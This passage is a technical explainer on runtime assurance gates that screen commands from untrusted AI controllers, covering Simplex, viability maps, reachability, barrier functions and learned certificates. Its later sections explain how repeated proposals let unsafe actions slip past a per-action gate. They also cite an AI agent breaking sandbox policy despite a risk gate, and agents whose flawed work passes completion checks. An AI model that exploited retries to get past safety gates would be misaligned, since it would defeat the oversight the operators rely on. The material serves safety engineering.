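# Runtime assurance of AI controllers under partial observation: which actions a safety gate can admit, and what reliability costs in usefulness

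## The gate, the fallback and the hidden state

Runtime assurance is a way of running a machine under a controller that nobody has been able to prove safe. A second, much simpler piece of software checks each command from that controller before it reaches the motors, brakes or valves. If a trusted backup controller could still keep the machine safe after the command, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The untrusted controller is the *generator*, which only proposes commands. It may be a neural network trained by trial and error, a language model that writes plans, or a human pilot. The check is the *gate*, which engineers also call a verifier, a safety filter or a shield, and the backup is the *fallback*.

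The older way to make a machine safe is to verify its controller before the machine runs. That is a demanding standard. According to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a probability of one in a billion, and designers have to deal with anything likelier. Large learned models are poorly suited to this kind of proof because formal verification scales badly to them and it is often unclear what to prove, as Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. A good benchmark score can't replace this proof, because it describes the model and not how the car or drone around it will behave.

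With a gate in place, the proof only has to cover the gate and the fallback. It gets no harder as the generator grows, and it survives when someone swaps the generator for a newer one. (Hobbs and colleagues do add that a gate is no excuse for having no confidence in the generator at all.)

The gate has to predict where a command would lead, but that depends on the machine's situation, which sensors often can't fully determine. A wet road can look like a dry one, and a command that is harmless on a dry road may cause a crash on a wet one.

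### How Simplex set the pattern

The pattern goes back to the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s to let factories change their software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a better way to run a process and demonstrated it on a pilot plant, but never got it into the factory. The technician who wrote the control code had left, the last attempt to modify that code had stopped production completely, and the line manager did not want another attempt.

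The usual protection against computer faults was to run copies of the software on several machines and take a majority vote. But copies share their bugs, so voting doesn't protect against design errors. It also produces what Sha and colleagues call the "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade one of three machines, the other two outvote it, however good the new version is. If they upgrade two, a bug in the new version brings down the system.

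They stopped requiring the redundant controllers to agree. Two controllers may send quite different commands, so long as both keep the plant within stated limits. A new, complicated controller can then run the plant while a simple one stands by and the monitor checks that the plant stays within its limits. The stand-by controller is part of a "safety unit", and in designs that include one, the application code can reach the rest of the system only through that unit. To demonstrate the scheme, the team balanced an inverted pendulum with a personal computer and invited the audience to put arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran. The changes could improve the balancing but not worsen it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, later applied the same scheme to a system for vapour deposition, a standard process in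 semiconductor manufacturing.

Lui Sha's favourite explanation, given in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), uses a slow sorting program that someone has proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast program runs first. It can rearrange the items but can't add, delete or change any, and one pass through the list then checks that it is in order. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program does the job, so the output is always correct, whatever the fast program does. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation on the idea, treats it as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the result has the safety of one and the features of the other.

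Controllers are harder to check than sorting, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is "correct". Sha instead checks whether the simple controller could still stabilise the state that follows the command. If it could, the command is accepted without proof that it is correct. His real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software was new and elaborate, while its secondary controller used control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The new software should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the old laws can handle.

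All of this assumes that the monitor can determine the plant's state, as Sha and colleagues openly state in 1995. That assumption is reasonable for a pendulum on a laboratory bench but much less so for a vehicle outdoors.

### A braking car

In a simple example, a car that cannot steer is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Every 0.5 s the generator proposes either to coast, which keeps the speed at 10 m/s, or to accelerate at 2 m/s². The fallback is full braking, which slows the car at 5 m/s² on a dry road and at 2.5 m/s² on a wet one.

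The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, which here is the distance to the obstacle, the car's speed, and whether the road is dry or wet. The *observation* is what the sensors report, which in this car is distance and speed but not the road surface. The *safety requirement* is a condition the state must meet at every moment, which here is that the car has not hit the obstacle.

A system can meet its safety requirement now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but cannot stop in time. So the test for an action has to cover what the fallback could still do afterwards. An action is *viable* if it keeps the system within its safety requirement and leaves the fallback able to keep it there. The *viability map* assigns to each state the set of actions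 viable there. This map is hard to compute for most real machines, but for the car it can be computed with school physics.

A car that brakes at rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. From 10 m/s, that is 10 m on the dry road and 20 m on the wet one. Coasting for half a second before braking adds 5 m. Accelerating for the same time covers 5.25 m and leaves the car at 11 m/s, from which it needs 12.1 m to stop on the dry road or 24.2 m on the wet one.

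| What the car does | Room needed, dry road | Room needed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at once (fallback) | 10 m | 20 m |
| Coasts for 0.5 s, then brakes | 15 m | 25 m |
| Accelerates for 0.5 s, then brakes | 17.35 m | 29.45 m |

Suppose the obstacle is 24 m away. Both proposals are viable on a dry road, but neither is viable on a wet road, where even coasting needs 25 m. The sensors give the same readings in both cases, so the gate cannot rule out either state. The *common admissible set* contains the actions that are viable in every state the gate cannot rule out. If C is the set of those states, the common admissible set is the intersection of the sets that the viability map assigns to the states in C. At 24 m the wet-road set is empty, so the intersection is empty too, and the car must brake.

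On a wet road, braking was correct. If the gate had let the car coast, the car would have had 19 m left but needed 20 m to stop, and it would have hit the obstacle at about 2.2 m/s. On a dry road, braking was unnecessary because the car needed only 10 m to stop and could have coasted another 14 m first.

At 26 m, coasting is viable on both surfaces but accelerating is viable only on the dry one, so the common admissible set contains only coasting. The car can coast for half a second even though the road surface is unknown. It then has 21 m left, and coasting again would need 25 m, so the gate brakes. On a wet road the car stops with one metre to spare. At 10 m/s it covers that metre in a tenth of a second, so a brake that took longer than this to respond would invalidate the calculation.

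The *admission set* is the set of actions the gate certifies at a given decision, using only what it can observe. A cautious gate keeps this set inside the common admissible set, and may make it smaller if its calculations are rough. A gate that accepts some risk may allow a larger set.

This formulation largely follows *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which does not count the fallback as one of the proposals. At 24 m, full braking works on both roads, so if it were a proposal, the common admissible set would contain it and would not be empty. Keeping the fallback separate distinguishes the finding that nothing can be certified from the finding that control should pass to the fallback.

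### Switching to the fallback, or altering the action

A Simplex gate outputs either the unmodified proposal or the fallback's command. Hobbs and colleagues describe the decision as a "probe step". The gate computes the state the proposal would lead to and checks whether the fallback could keep the system safe from there. The table above shows this calculation.

If the gate does this by simulating the fallback, it has to simulate for long enough. The 2026 paper *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* states that, for a fallback that brakes to a stop, the look-ahead must exceed the stopping time. The car needs 2 s to stop on the dry road and 4 s on the wet one. Suppose the gate simulates only 3 s past the probe step, and the car is 24 m from the obstacle on a road known to be wet. After coasting, 19 m remain, and three seconds of braking cover 18.75 m. The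 simulation ends with the car 25 cm from the obstacle and still moving at 2.5 m/s. Coasting passes the check because no collision occurs within the simulated time.

Switching is also abrupt. Passengers notice when a car can intervene only by braking fully, and rapid flipping between controllers wears out actuators. A second family of gates, which Hobbs and colleagues call active set invariance filters, therefore changes the proposal as little as possible. At each step, the gate solves a small optimisation problem to find the command that satisfies the safety constraints with the smallest squared distance from the proposal. A proposal that already satisfies the constraints is at distance zero, so it passes unchanged.

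The car example shows the difference. Suppose the road is known to be wet, the obstacle is 26 m away and the generator proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². A switching gate would brake fully. An altering gate with a continuous range of commands would let the car accelerate at about 0.47 m/s², the most that still leaves room to stop. At 24 m, the altering gate would brake at about 0.48 m/s², while the switching gate would brake at 2.5 m/s². These figures leave no margin for stopping. The filters that Hobbs and colleagues simulate on a similar problem are slightly more conservative than their switching gates, because the constraint starts to restrict commands before the system reaches the boundary.

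A gate that can alter actions but can't tell a wet road from a dry one still has to use the wet-road limit, which holds the car back unnecessarily when the road is dry. But altering the action does show that the set of admissible actions at 24 m was empty partly because so few actions were proposed. If gentle braking had been among them, the gate would have had an action it could admit on both surfaces.

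A switching gate also needs a rule for giving control back. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned models in machines, lists such a rule among the requirements for safe switching, along with a justified region of recoverable states and enough lead time to cover delays. An unlatched gate returns control as soon as a proposal passes the check again, while a latched gate keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a human's approval. The difference matters for the car at 24 m because braking reveals the road surface. After half a second the speed is 7.5 m/s if the road is dry and 8.75 m/s if it is wet. On the dry road both proposals are viable again, and an unlatched gate would return control to the generator. On the wet road the brakes stay on, because coasting needs 19.69 m and the car has only 19.31 m.

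*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) lets the generator take the system outside the region where the fallback is known to work, provided it supplies a sequence of future commands that leads back. The gate simulates the sequence, executes only the first command and stores the rest. If no valid sequence arrives at the next step, the gate uses the stored commands to bring the system back, and the fallback keeps control from then on. The gate can admit more actions this way than by relying on the fallback alone, but it needs more computation while the machine is running.

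### Reliability and usefulness

A gate can admit an action that is not viable or refuse one that is. Because sensors are noisy, each error has a probability. *Reliability* is one minus alpha, where alpha is the probability that the admission set contains a nonviable action. *Usefulness* is one minus beta, where beta is the probability that the gate refuses a given viable action. (Hobbs and colleagues swap the letters, using alpha for false alarms and beta for missed detections.) Both reliability and usefulness depend on the true state. At 24 m, a gate that always brakes has a reliability of one on the wet road and a usefulness of zero for coasting on the dry road. A gate that always lets the car coast has a reliability of zero on the wet road and a usefulness of one for coasting on the dry road.

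Experience with Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16 fighters up when they are about to fly into the ground, suggests that lost usefulness can also reduce safety. Its designers ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would remove its protection. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares the "filter-inactive sets" of three gate designs that work by checking a backup plan. These sets are the conditions under which each gate leaves the controller's proposed action unchanged.

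Needless refusals can come from a limited fallback as well as from hidden state. Wan and colleagues note that a nonviable action is one that lacks a certificate, not necessarily one that leads to disaster. A driver who could swerve might coast safely at 24 m on a wet road, but the gate refuses this action because its fallback can only brake. A better fallback would enlarge the viable set without any new sensor.

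To judge a gate, one has to know what is hidden from it, how it forms its admission set from what it can observe, what it guarantees and on which assumptions, and what it refuses that the true state would have allowed. For the car, the road surface is hidden, and the gate admits whatever is viable on both wet and dry roads. It guarantees no collision, provided that the two braking rates are right, the brakes respond at once, the obstacle stays put and the car starts with room to stop on a wet road. On a dry road at 10 m/s, the gate unnecessarily forbids coasting between 25 m and 15 m from the obstacle, and accelerating between 29.45 m and 17.35 m.

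## How the viable actions are computed or bounded

A few lines of school physics were enough to find every viable action for the braking car. Most machines also turn, climb or swing, and finding their viable actions is often the hardest part of building a gate, even when the sensors measure the state exactly. For now, we assume exact measurements.

### The viability kernel

Hobbs and colleagues call a set of states control invariant if, from every state in it, some control within the machine's limits keeps the system in the set forever. The *viability kernel* is the largest such set in which the safety requirement holds. No controller can prevent a violation once the system is outside this set.

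One example is a spacecraft that moves in a straight line towards an object and can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² in either direction. At a closing speed of v m/s, it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so the kernel contains every state in which the object is at least that far away. When the object is 8 m away, the spacecraft may approach at up to 4 m/s.

The viability map follows from the kernel. An action is viable if the system meets the safety requirement throughout the action and ends in the kernel. Suppose the craft is 8 m away, closing at 3 m/s, and each command lasts one second. An acceleration of a leaves the craft with a speed of 3 + a and a distance of 5 − a/2. The new state is in the kernel if (3 + a)² ≤ 2(5 − a/2), so the viable actions run from full braking to an acceleration of 0.14 m/s².

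This assumes that the fallback brakes as hard as the craft can. A fallback that used only half the thrust would need 9 m to stop from 3 m/s, so at 8 m it could not prevent a collision, although the craft is still in the kernel. A gate therefore needs the *recoverable set*, the states from which its own fallback keeps the system safe. This set is never larger than the kernel and is usually smaller.

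### Value functions on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the kernel and the best possible fallback together. It starts from a function l(x) that measures how far the state x is from violating the safety requirement and is negative if x already violates it. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts at x and the controller does as well as possible from then on. The kernel is the set of states where V is zero or more. For a system that moves in discrete steps, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the equation that V must satisfy:

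V(x) = min { l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

Here f(x, u) is the state that follows x under action u. The equation takes a minimum because V(x) can't exceed the present margin l(x), and a maximum because the controller picks the action with the best future. V appears on both sides, so a computer starts with V = l and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing.

A coarse version of the spacecraft example, with distance and speed as whole numbers, shows how this works. At each step the craft changes its speed by at most one and then moves by its new speed. It is 2 m from the obstacle with a speed of 3, so V starts at 2. Each pass of the computation accounts for one more step. On the first pass, the best action is to slow to 2, which brings the craft to distance 0, so V falls to 0. The second pass includes the next step, when the craft is still moving at 2 and overshoots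 by at least a metre. V falls to −1 and stays there on later passes, so the collision is unavoidable.

Once V is known, the gate admits an action u if V(f(x, u)) is zero or more, and the fallback takes the action that maximises this value. The same method can account for gusts of wind or other drivers. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) describes the version with an opponent, in which the controller maximises the lowest V the opponent can force.

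The drawback is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In an example from *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) with 101 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,201 points and six need more than a trillion, which fill several terabytes. By the same arithmetic, seven variables would need about 860 terabytes. In practice the limit is five or six variables, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), and even small problems take seconds to minutes. A robot arm has at least two variables per joint, position and speed, so an arm with three joints already reaches that limit. Engineers therefore solve these problems before deployment, for simplified models. Wang and colleagues do this for a car on a race track, whose five variables are its two position coordinates,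 heading, speed and turn rate.

### Simulating the fallback into a backup set

A gate can avoid the grid by simulating the fallback from the one state it is interested in. The danger is that the simulation stops too early, as it did for the car with a three-second look-ahead. The remedy that Hobbs and colleagues describe is a *backup set*, a small set of states in which the fallback is already known to keep the system safely for ever. After the probe step, the gate simulates the fallback and admits the proposal if two conditions hold:

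- every state along the simulated path meets the safety requirement
- the path ends in the backup set.

The simulation covers the time until the system reaches the backup set, and the properties of that set cover everything afterwards.

Small backup sets are often easy to find. A ground vehicle can use the states in which it is stopped somewhere safe. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so it can use states in which it circles. In one of the tutorial's examples, a 50 kg spacecraft must stay half a kilometre from another one, with thrusters that can change its speed by only a centimetre per second each second. Its backup set consists of orbits around the other craft that keep that distance without thrust, and its fallback is a plan for reaching one of them.

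This method scales much better than a grid because simulating a single path takes little computation even when the state has many variables. However, the gate checks the path only at sampled moments, so the system could break the requirement between two of them unless the designer adds a margin. Prediction errors also grow with the length of the path. Designers can shorten the simulation, and so reduce the work at run time, by doing more work before deployment to compute a larger backup set.

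### Control barrier functions

The gates that alter an action as little as possible need a formula that tells them how far to alter it. The usual one is a *control barrier function*, a smooth function h of the state that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary. To keep the system in the set, it is enough that h never falls when it is zero. But a constraint that only applies exactly on the boundary is of little practical use, because a real system would be across before the gate reacted. The standard condition therefore applies everywhere in the set:

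dh/dt ≥ −r·h

The positive number r sets how fast the system may approach the boundary. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks as h does, so h never becomes negative. More generally, any increasing function of h that is zero at zero can replace r·h.

For the spacecraft, h = 2d − v² works, where d is the distance and v the closing speed. Its rate of change is −2v(1 + a). At 8 m and 3 m/s, h is 7, and the condition becomes 6(1 + a) ≤ 7r. With r = 1, the craft may accelerate at up to 0.17 m/s². With r = 0.5, it must brake at 0.42 m/s² or more. Both values of r are safe, but the smaller one rules out useful actions, including the slight acceleration that the exact calculation allowed for a whole second.

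The gate chooses the command closest to the proposal that satisfies this inequality. For many machines the inequality is linear in the command, so the search is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve in real time. If the generator proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² and r is 1, the spacecraft accelerates at 0.17 m/s².

Using h is much easier than finding it. Distance, the obvious candidate for the spacecraft, fails because thrust changes the speed at once but the distance only later, so the inequality does not contain the command and cannot constrain it. Wang and colleagues note that there is no general method for finding h, that limits on the controls make the search harder, and that a valid h often describes a smaller set than the kernel. For systems with polynomial equations, sum-of-squares optimisation can search for h automatically, but it too requires a lot of computation when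 there are many variables.

### Which way to be wrong

All these methods are approximate in practice, and the direction of the error matters more than its size. An *inner approximation* leaves out some states from which the fallback could still keep the system safe, while an *outer approximation* includes some states from which the fallback could not.

Suppose the designer assumes the spacecraft's thrust is 0.8 m/s² when it is really 1 m/s². The gate then requires 10 m of room at 4 m/s, when 8 m is enough. The craft stays safe, but the gate refuses some viable actions, so beta rises. If the designer instead assumes 1.25 m/s², the gate allows the craft to be 6.4 m from the object at 4 m/s. Even at full thrust, the craft then hits the object at about 1.8 m/s. Alpha is no longer zero, and no later decision by the gate can prevent the collision.

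When engineers can't compute the recoverable set exactly, they look for an inner approximation, which is a set they can prove lies inside the true one. An inner approximation keeps the guarantee whatever its shape. The system might drift out of the approximate set while the fallback is in control, but it stays within the true recoverable set, and the gate rejects proposals until it can certify one again. Learned approximations are harder to rely on because nobody knows in advance whether they wrongly include unrecoverable states or leave out recoverable ones.

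### Learned value functions

A neural network can represent V without a grid. In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) trained one without precomputed solutions, by sampling states and penalising the network wherever its output failed to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The computing resources needed depended on how complicated the solution was, not directly on the number of variables. They demonstrated the method on a nine-variable collision problem for several vehicles and a ten-variable narrow-passage problem.

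But the equation guarantees safety only if V satisfies it everywhere, and a trained network never quite does. *ConDR* (2026) examines the sign of the remaining error. A positive error pushes the learned value above the true one, so the gate classes some unsafe states as safe, which makes its safe set an outer approximation of the true one. The paper looks instead for subsolutions, functions that underestimate the true value.

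A simpler remedy is to raise the learned value a state must exceed to be admitted. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) proposed an error bound for DeepReach solutions that sets this threshold at the highest value the network gives to any state from which its own fallback fails. The states above the threshold form a safe set. However, a single badly misjudged state raises the threshold for all the others, and because nobody can check every state, the bound has to be estimated from samples.

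Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow for a few failures. Their test goes as follows. Choose a threshold for the learned value. Draw N states at random from the set above it, run the learned fallback from each in simulation, and count the k runs that end in a violation. Then find a failure rate p for which

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of (N choose i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ c

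The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure rate were p. If this is no more than a tiny number c, then with confidence 1 − c the unsafe share of the set is at most p. With no failures, the condition reduces to (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ c.

They tested this on three vehicles that must not collide, a problem with nine state variables. With c set to 10⁻¹⁶, 3,684,118 runs without a failure certify that 99.999% of a set is safe. One larger set produced 731 failures in the same number of runs. Tolerating failures lowered the certified level from 99.999% to 99.974% but let the volume of the safe set grow from 0.56 to 0.81. They also retrained the network on the simulated outcomes, weighting optimistic errors a thousand times more heavily than cautious ones. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, no set reached 99.99% before retraining, but a set with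 a volume of 0.19 did afterward.

*Conformal calibration* is another way to get the same result, and Lin and Bansal proved that the two methods are equivalent. It ranks the N test runs by a score, here how close each run came to a violation. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. So the probability that it is safe is at least (N − k)/(N + 1), or about 99.98% for the set with 731 failures. That figure is an average over all possible test samples. For the sample actually drawn, the binomial condition above limits how far the true rate could plausibly be from that average.

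Both guarantees cover simulated runs of a fixed length, under the learned fallback, that start at states drawn at random from the set. In operation, the generator chooses where the machine goes, and a generator optimized for speed will keep it near the boundary of the set. If the 0.02% of bad states lie there, the machine may meet them far more often than in the test. So p is not the same as alpha, and someone would have to argue separately that the states at which the fallback takes over resemble those in the test.

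The loss of usefulness can also be large. Hu points out that if the failures are concentrated in one region, the standard procedure still raises the threshold everywhere and excludes good states where the network was right.

### Proving a learned certificate

The alternative to sampling is to prove that the learned function satisfies its conditions at every state. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) does this for networks that score a state and an action together, which a gate can use without a separate model of where the action leads. The verification is an optimisation problem with integer variables and quadratic constraints. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on a method that cycles through searching for counterexamples, retraining the network on them and attempting a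 formal proof. It argues for searching the whole state space systematically, because counterexamples from across the space better show where the network is wrong.

Language models can also write certificates. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) has a model propose a formula, such as a barrier function, along with a controller. Automatic solvers then search for a counterexample to the conditions the formula must meet, or show that none exists. If the solvers time out, a language model tries to write a proof for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In one example, the solvers settled three of four conditions but could not settle the fourth, which contained a cosine. The Lean proof succeeded on the third attempt. The model and checker work much like a generator and its gate, since the model may propose anything and only the checker has to be right.

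The system verified 81 of 105 problems, including 40 of the 51 that at least one of five earlier tools could handle. Together, the earlier tools verified 19 of those 51 by their own standards, but only 11 of their certificates held when Cao and colleagues applied the exact conditions. Of the other eight, four held only up to a numerical tolerance and four failed the stricter check, so a gate built on any of the eight would have had a certificate without a proof.

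The method checks the safe set defined by the proposed formula but does not try to enlarge it. A verified certificate may therefore be a very small inner approximation, which keeps a machine safe by severely limiting what it can do.

### Three ways to decide when to switch

Experiments that run several kinds of gate on the same task show most clearly how much these choices matter in practice. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) looked for the switching rule that lets an untrusted controller act as often as possible without allowing a violation.

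A simple example is a system with three states: home, a corridor and a crash. At home, the safe controller stays put and the untrusted one enters the corridor. From the corridor, both controllers lead to the crash. A gate that checks only whether the next state is safe will let the system into the corridor. Checking a fixed number of steps ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because the corridor could be longer than that. A gate that checks whether the next state is in the recoverable set, which contains only home, keeps the system out of the corridor.

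Now suppose the untrusted controller turns round in the corridor and returns home, while the safe controller still crashes if it takes over there. The untrusted controller could run forever without an accident, so the corridor is in the viability kernel. But with this fallback the recoverable set is still only home, so the gate never lets the untrusted controller act.

Miller and colleagues learn the switching rule by reinforcement learning. The rule earns up to one point for each step under the untrusted controller, and a violation subtracts 1/(gⁿ(1 − g)) points, where n is the number of states. Points and penalties are discounted by a factor g per step, so a run can earn at most 1/(1 − g) points in total. If a fixed rule ever allows a violation, it does so within n steps, because otherwise it would repeat a state and loop forever. Even after discounting, the penalty then outweighs the points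 earned, so any rule that allows a violation has a negative score. If the best rule scores zero or more, it is safe, and no other safe rule scores higher.

For an aircraft, n is so large that the penalty would be unusable, so the experiments replace n with the number of steps in a run, 150 or 400. With g at 0.995, the penalty is then about 420 or 1,490 points.

The experiments simulated one or more followers keeping close behind a leader. The untrusted controller was more aggressive, and in most scenarios the safe controller didn't accelerate to catch up. The experiments compared the learned rule with two rules that predict future states. One simulated the untrusted controller from the current state. The other computed a set guaranteed to contain every state that controller could reach, allowing for error in the initial state. The table gives the share of time each rule let the untrusted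 controller act, averaged over three starting conditions, except in the four-follower scenario, which had only one.

| Scenario | Simulation | Reachability | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control on a straight road | 68% | 15% | 64% |
| Following a turning leader | 67% | 26% | 50% |
| The same with an obstacle | 52% | 77% | 52% |
| Aircraft among terrain and buildings | 66% | 65% | 88% |
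| Four followers and an obstacle | not run | 54% | 47% |

Simulation's other results for cruise control look good, but it violated the safety requirement on collisions in two of the three runs. Reachability did so in one. This is odd, because both rules used an exactly derived recoverable set, which should rule out a violation in any run that starts inside it. In the other scenarios the recoverable set was too hard to compute, so both rules checked only whether the predicted states were safe, which is the mistake in the corridor example. Both rules avoided collisions in those scenarios, but they had no guarantee of doing so.

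The learned rule had no violations. For the aircraft, it decided in under 4 milliseconds, against about 185 for reachability and 366 for simulation, and it let the untrusted controller act most. In a further 100 randomised aircraft trials, the untrusted controller acted 89% of the time under the learned rule and 48% under reachability. But reachability let the untrusted controller act more in both scenarios with an obstacle and simple turning vehicles, so the rule found by training there was safe but not the best.

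These percentages only roughly indicate usefulness (one minus beta), because they also count the moments when refusing was correct. They also depend on the goal. When Miller and colleagues rewarded the cruise-control rule for holding its position behind the leader, it let the untrusted controller act only 5.6% of the time.

The theorem covers the best possible rule, whereas the experiments used neural networks that had passed test runs. Under Lin and Bansal's condition, 100 trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. The learned rule also depends on the untrusted controller it was trained with. It may let that controller into the corridor because the controller always turns round, in which case it will also let in a replacement that doesn't.

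## A guarantee that holds whatever the AI proposes

A switching rule trained around one generator may fail with the next, so someone would have to check it again after every update. Wan and colleagues work out what a gate must guarantee to make this rechecking unnecessary. They start from a kind of gate that tests each proposed action separately. Such a gate is not good enough, even though it rarely passes a bad action.

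### How retries defeat a good test

Suppose a test wrongly admits any given nonviable action 5% of the time. The generator proposes an action and, if the gate refuses it, proposes another. In the example that Wan and colleagues give, every available action is nonviable, and each test uses its own noisy measurement, so the errors are independent. The chance of refusing ten bad actions in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With probability 0.40, then, at least one gets through and the machine executes it. After 50 tries the probability is 0.92. For an error rate of p per action and k independent tries, it is

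1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

which approaches one as k grows.

The test has the advertised error rate of 0.05 for each individual action. But alpha is the probability that the admission set contains at least one nonviable action, which here is 0.40 or 0.92. This can happen even if the generator isn't malicious, as long as it keeps proposing actions, which planners normally do.

How much the risk grows with the number of proposals depends on whether the gate's errors coincide. Suppose the car is 24 m from the obstacle on a wet road, where neither coasting nor accelerating is viable, and its friction sensor wrongly reads "dry" 5% of the time. If the gate judges every proposal to coast or accelerate by the same reading, it admits all of them when that reading is wrong and none otherwise, so fifty proposals are no riskier than one. If it takes a fresh reading for each proposal and the errors are independent,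 ten proposals raise the risk to 0.40.

The worst case is a test whose errors never coincide. For example, a test might always admit exactly one of 20 nonviable actions, picked at random. Each action then has a 5% chance of passing, but the admission set always contains a nonviable action. In general, alpha can lie anywhere between p and the smaller of k times p and one.

These examples make the pessimistic assumption that every proposal is bad. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for a mixture of good and bad candidates when the system picks at random among those the checker accepts. Suppose one proposal in ten is viable, and the checker accepts 90% of viable actions and 5% of nonviable ones. Then 9% of all proposals are viable and pass, while 4.5% are nonviable and pass, so a third of the admitted actions are nonviable. With one try, the machine executes a nonviable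 action 4.5% of the time. With ten tries the figure is about 26%, and it approaches 33% as the number of tries grows.

That ceiling holds only if the generator selects actions without regard to whether they are viable. Among ten such proposals, the gate admits at least one nonviable action 37% of the time, so a generator that selected nonviable actions whenever the gate admitted them could execute one that often.

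### Measurements of repeated sampling

Some robots already work this way. *DiVeR* (2026) describes one that samples several short action sequences from a learned policy and executes the one that a learned checker scores highest. But most measurements of how repeated sampling affects safety or correctness come from software and mathematics, where it is easier to find out afterwards whether an accepted answer was right.

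*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a gate with retries. It ran an AI agent in a sandboxed command-line environment, where a second model scored the risk of each command. The gate refused commands that scored above a threshold and let the agent try something else. The agent had broken the sandbox's policy in 34% of 7,200 earlier episodes without a gate. One can calculate from those logs how often it would have broken the policy if every refusal had ended the episode.

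| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if a refusal ended the episode | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Harm in live runs with retries | 28.8% | 16.5% |

An operator who tolerated harm in up to 25% of episodes and relied on the first row would have approved the lenient gate, but harm exceeded that limit in the live runs. This agent wasn't trying to evade the gate. Some of the extra harm may come from working longer, since every further command is another chance to break the policy. The figures don't separate that effect from repeated attempts at actions the gate had refused.

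Proposals accepted after several attempts also deserve less trust. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had people re-check answers to mathematics problems that an automatic checker had accepted. Of the accepted answers, 28% were wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Harder problems probably explain much of the rise, because a model that is seldom right gives the checker few correct answers to accept. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) derives the same effect for hard prompts, where the probability of a false acceptance grows with the number of samples. Having another AI check the answers would have helped only partly. The better of the two language models they tested judged 24% of the answers in the five-to-eight-attempt group wrong, about half the human figure.

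One response is to stop early. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, assigned a penalty to wrong programs that pass their tests and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a right one, the best number was sometimes zero.

Another approach is to check each candidate several times, but checkers tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single judgement raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers on that benchmark from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a science benchmark it cut the rate by a quarter, so the effect of extra checks has to be measured case by case.

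A measured error rate may also not hold when the generator is replaced, because it is usually an average over one generator's mistakes, and another generator makes different ones. Iyengar compared 17 language models on the same fixed programming tests, and the share of wrong programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. (Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models' *accepted* programs are more often wrong is compatible with this, since weaker models write many more wrong programs to begin with.) For checkers that give a score, resetting the threshold for each generator removed the effect, but every new generator then needs a new calibration, which the gate was supposed to make unnecessary.

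The measured rate also depends on the choice of test cases. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) study gates that check whether a software agent has finished its task. Once repaired, their gates accepted none of 209 deliberately spoiled pieces of work. They then froze the gates and spoiled the work in new ways, such as keeping a document's headings but deleting the text beneath them, and the gates accepted 14 of 60 pieces (23.3%). They also note that published reliability figures leave out how many retries an agent gets, so a system allowed one attempt and a system allowed ten can have the same published figure. They suspect that the error rate rises with each attempt, because each refusal gives the agent a hint about what will pass, but they have not measured this.

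### The rules of the game

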